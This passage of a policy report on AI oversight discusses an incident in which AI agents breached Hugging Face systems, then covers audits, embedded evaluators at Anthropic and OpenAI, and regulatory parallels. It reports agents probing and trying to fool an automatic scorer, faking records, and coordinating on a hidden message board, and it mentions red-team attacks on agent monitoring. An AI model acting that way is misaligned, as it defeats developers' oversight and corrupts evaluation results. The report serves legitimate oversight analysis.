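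Outsiders could not have answered most of these questions. The transcripts suggest that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas accounts of the breach had described them stealing the benchmark's answers. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag (the secret code that proves success) if they had obtained it in an unintended way. But OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting flags they had already worked out.

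The faked records also affect whether the breach was a critical safety incident under California law. The law lists four kinds of incident, and the breach could fit only the one about deception "against the frontier developer". In the cases the investigators saw, agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a person. It is debatable whether fooling a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer.

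OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could warn readers if OpenAI removed something important without an agreed description, and they reported no such removal. One redaction they described covered how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

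The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether agents would do something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's plans to fix it. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain a great deal, but the investigators could not pursue this. Readers got a good account of what the agents did, but the scope and the redaction left them with little idea of why training had made the agents willing to do it.

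The choice of records matters as much as the right to redact. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They judged from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Any auditor can use this check when a company keeps two separate records of the same events.

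The visit was originally planned for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the team substantially revised its findings each time, so a short visit can give a misleading result. The team also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The team noticed errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Another developer's model might be safer, but using one would have required OpenAI to let its transcripts leave the company.

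### Audits with stated levels of confidence

Audits, unlike investigations, can happen before a failure. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims. These auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal models, security and decision-making. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

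Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers of an audit how much the auditor had to take on trust. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on the company's information and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors get more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Auditors would take still less on trust at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

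The Hugging Face investigation is hard to place on this scale because its access was deeper than AAL-1 suggests, but it covered only a few days of one incident and depended on OpenAI for its data. A reader who knew only that "independent experts" had examined OpenAI might have assumed a much more extensive investigation.

Audits can also fail because the company usually pays the auditor, who may fear losing the client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also propose a body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. METR avoids the problem by taking donations, which makes it less dependent on developers but more dependent on donors. It received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

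An old audit can also mislead, so the proposal would make findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, for example, when a developer gives a model new tools.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can examine models during training and internal use.

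METR has used inside access to find faults that no customer could find. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents, and in October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the companies together, whether or not they were about to release anything, but each company had to approve any of its confidential information that the report included.

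On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms they will work under. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

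OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire will analyse models as they train. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception. The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

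| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Limited to the agreed work, which covers training, tests and internal use |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Free with pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
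| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto and can redact only narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

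Von Arx's objection is strong. OpenAI's staff found the agents' first message board while investigating an outage, and an evaluator with access to internal messages might have heard about it that day. The rule on conversations also discourages whistleblowing, since an employee with a serious concern may want to describe it before OpenAI gets involved.

Anthropic's terms are better, but they don't solve the problem of scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. They could partly compensate by choosing some projects at random, so that no team could be sure of escaping review.

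Embedded evaluators also can't stop a release or an internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if findings don't affect a company's decisions. A company can also withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic withheld pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute only days before Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators.

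### Nuclear plants and drug trials

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Another close parallel is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The plant must give them office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Unlike METR, the inspectors work for an authority that can penalise the operator or shut the plant, and they don't need the operator's consent to be there.

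Resident inspectors can still miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors were on site. Inspectors at an AI company would have a harder job, because nuclear engineers know far more about how steel fails than anyone knows about how a new model might fail.

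Drug regulation shows how an authority can learn a good deal about a product years before anyone can buy it. An American company generally has to file an application with the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, then wait 30 days while the agency decides whether to block the trial. During the trial, the company has 15 days to report any serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

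A similar rule for AI could require a filing before a developer lets a new model work on its training systems. The reporting duty would be easier to copy than the 30-day wait, which would be awkward for models that change every week and much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic took to test Mythos Preview. A clinical trial also tests a fixed substance on a known number of patients, whereas a developer may retrain its model halfway through.

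### Secrets, security, cost and staff

Developers reasonably fear that inspectors will leak their trade secrets, especially if the same organisation works for several companies. Anthropic addresses this by withholding details of model architecture in most cases and barring METR's embedded team from sharing its work, even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. These restrictions protect many trade secrets while still letting the team study how models behave.

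Security is a more serious objection, because anyone who holds confidential information can lose it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's own computers, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

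Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of regular reports to come at the start, when a developer has to list its internal models and set up a process, but they have not estimated the amount. If the work took ten people at $500,000 each per year, the total of $5 million would equal about 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The same expense would be a much larger burden for a small company, so the length of a report should depend on the risk and on how much has changed since the last one.

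Regulators' lack of staff is harder to fix. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. Placing six people at each of five companies would take up 30 of the AI Office's 40 safety staff. Private auditors could do much of the work, but the Office would still need enough experts to recognise a poor audit.

### What was in place by December 2026

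| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registration | New York's portal is open; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential quarterly summaries in California, and in New York from 2027 |
| Wider incident reporting | OpenAI has published its promised disclosure framework and used it; California is considering broader rules |
| Independent audits | Illinois will require compliance audits under a law that takes effect in 2027 |
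| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic and starting at OpenAI, by agreement with each company |
| EU teams inside developers | Hungary's proposal only |

OpenAI and five other companies also promised independent assessments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its new programme partly as a way of keeping that promise.

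California has since taken a route that doesn't depend on any company's agreement. In November it sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI's first reports under its own framework had covered six incidents. The state has yet to prove its claim, and the two counts may use different definitions. But a court can order a company to produce internal records, including ones it would not have shown an invited evaluator.
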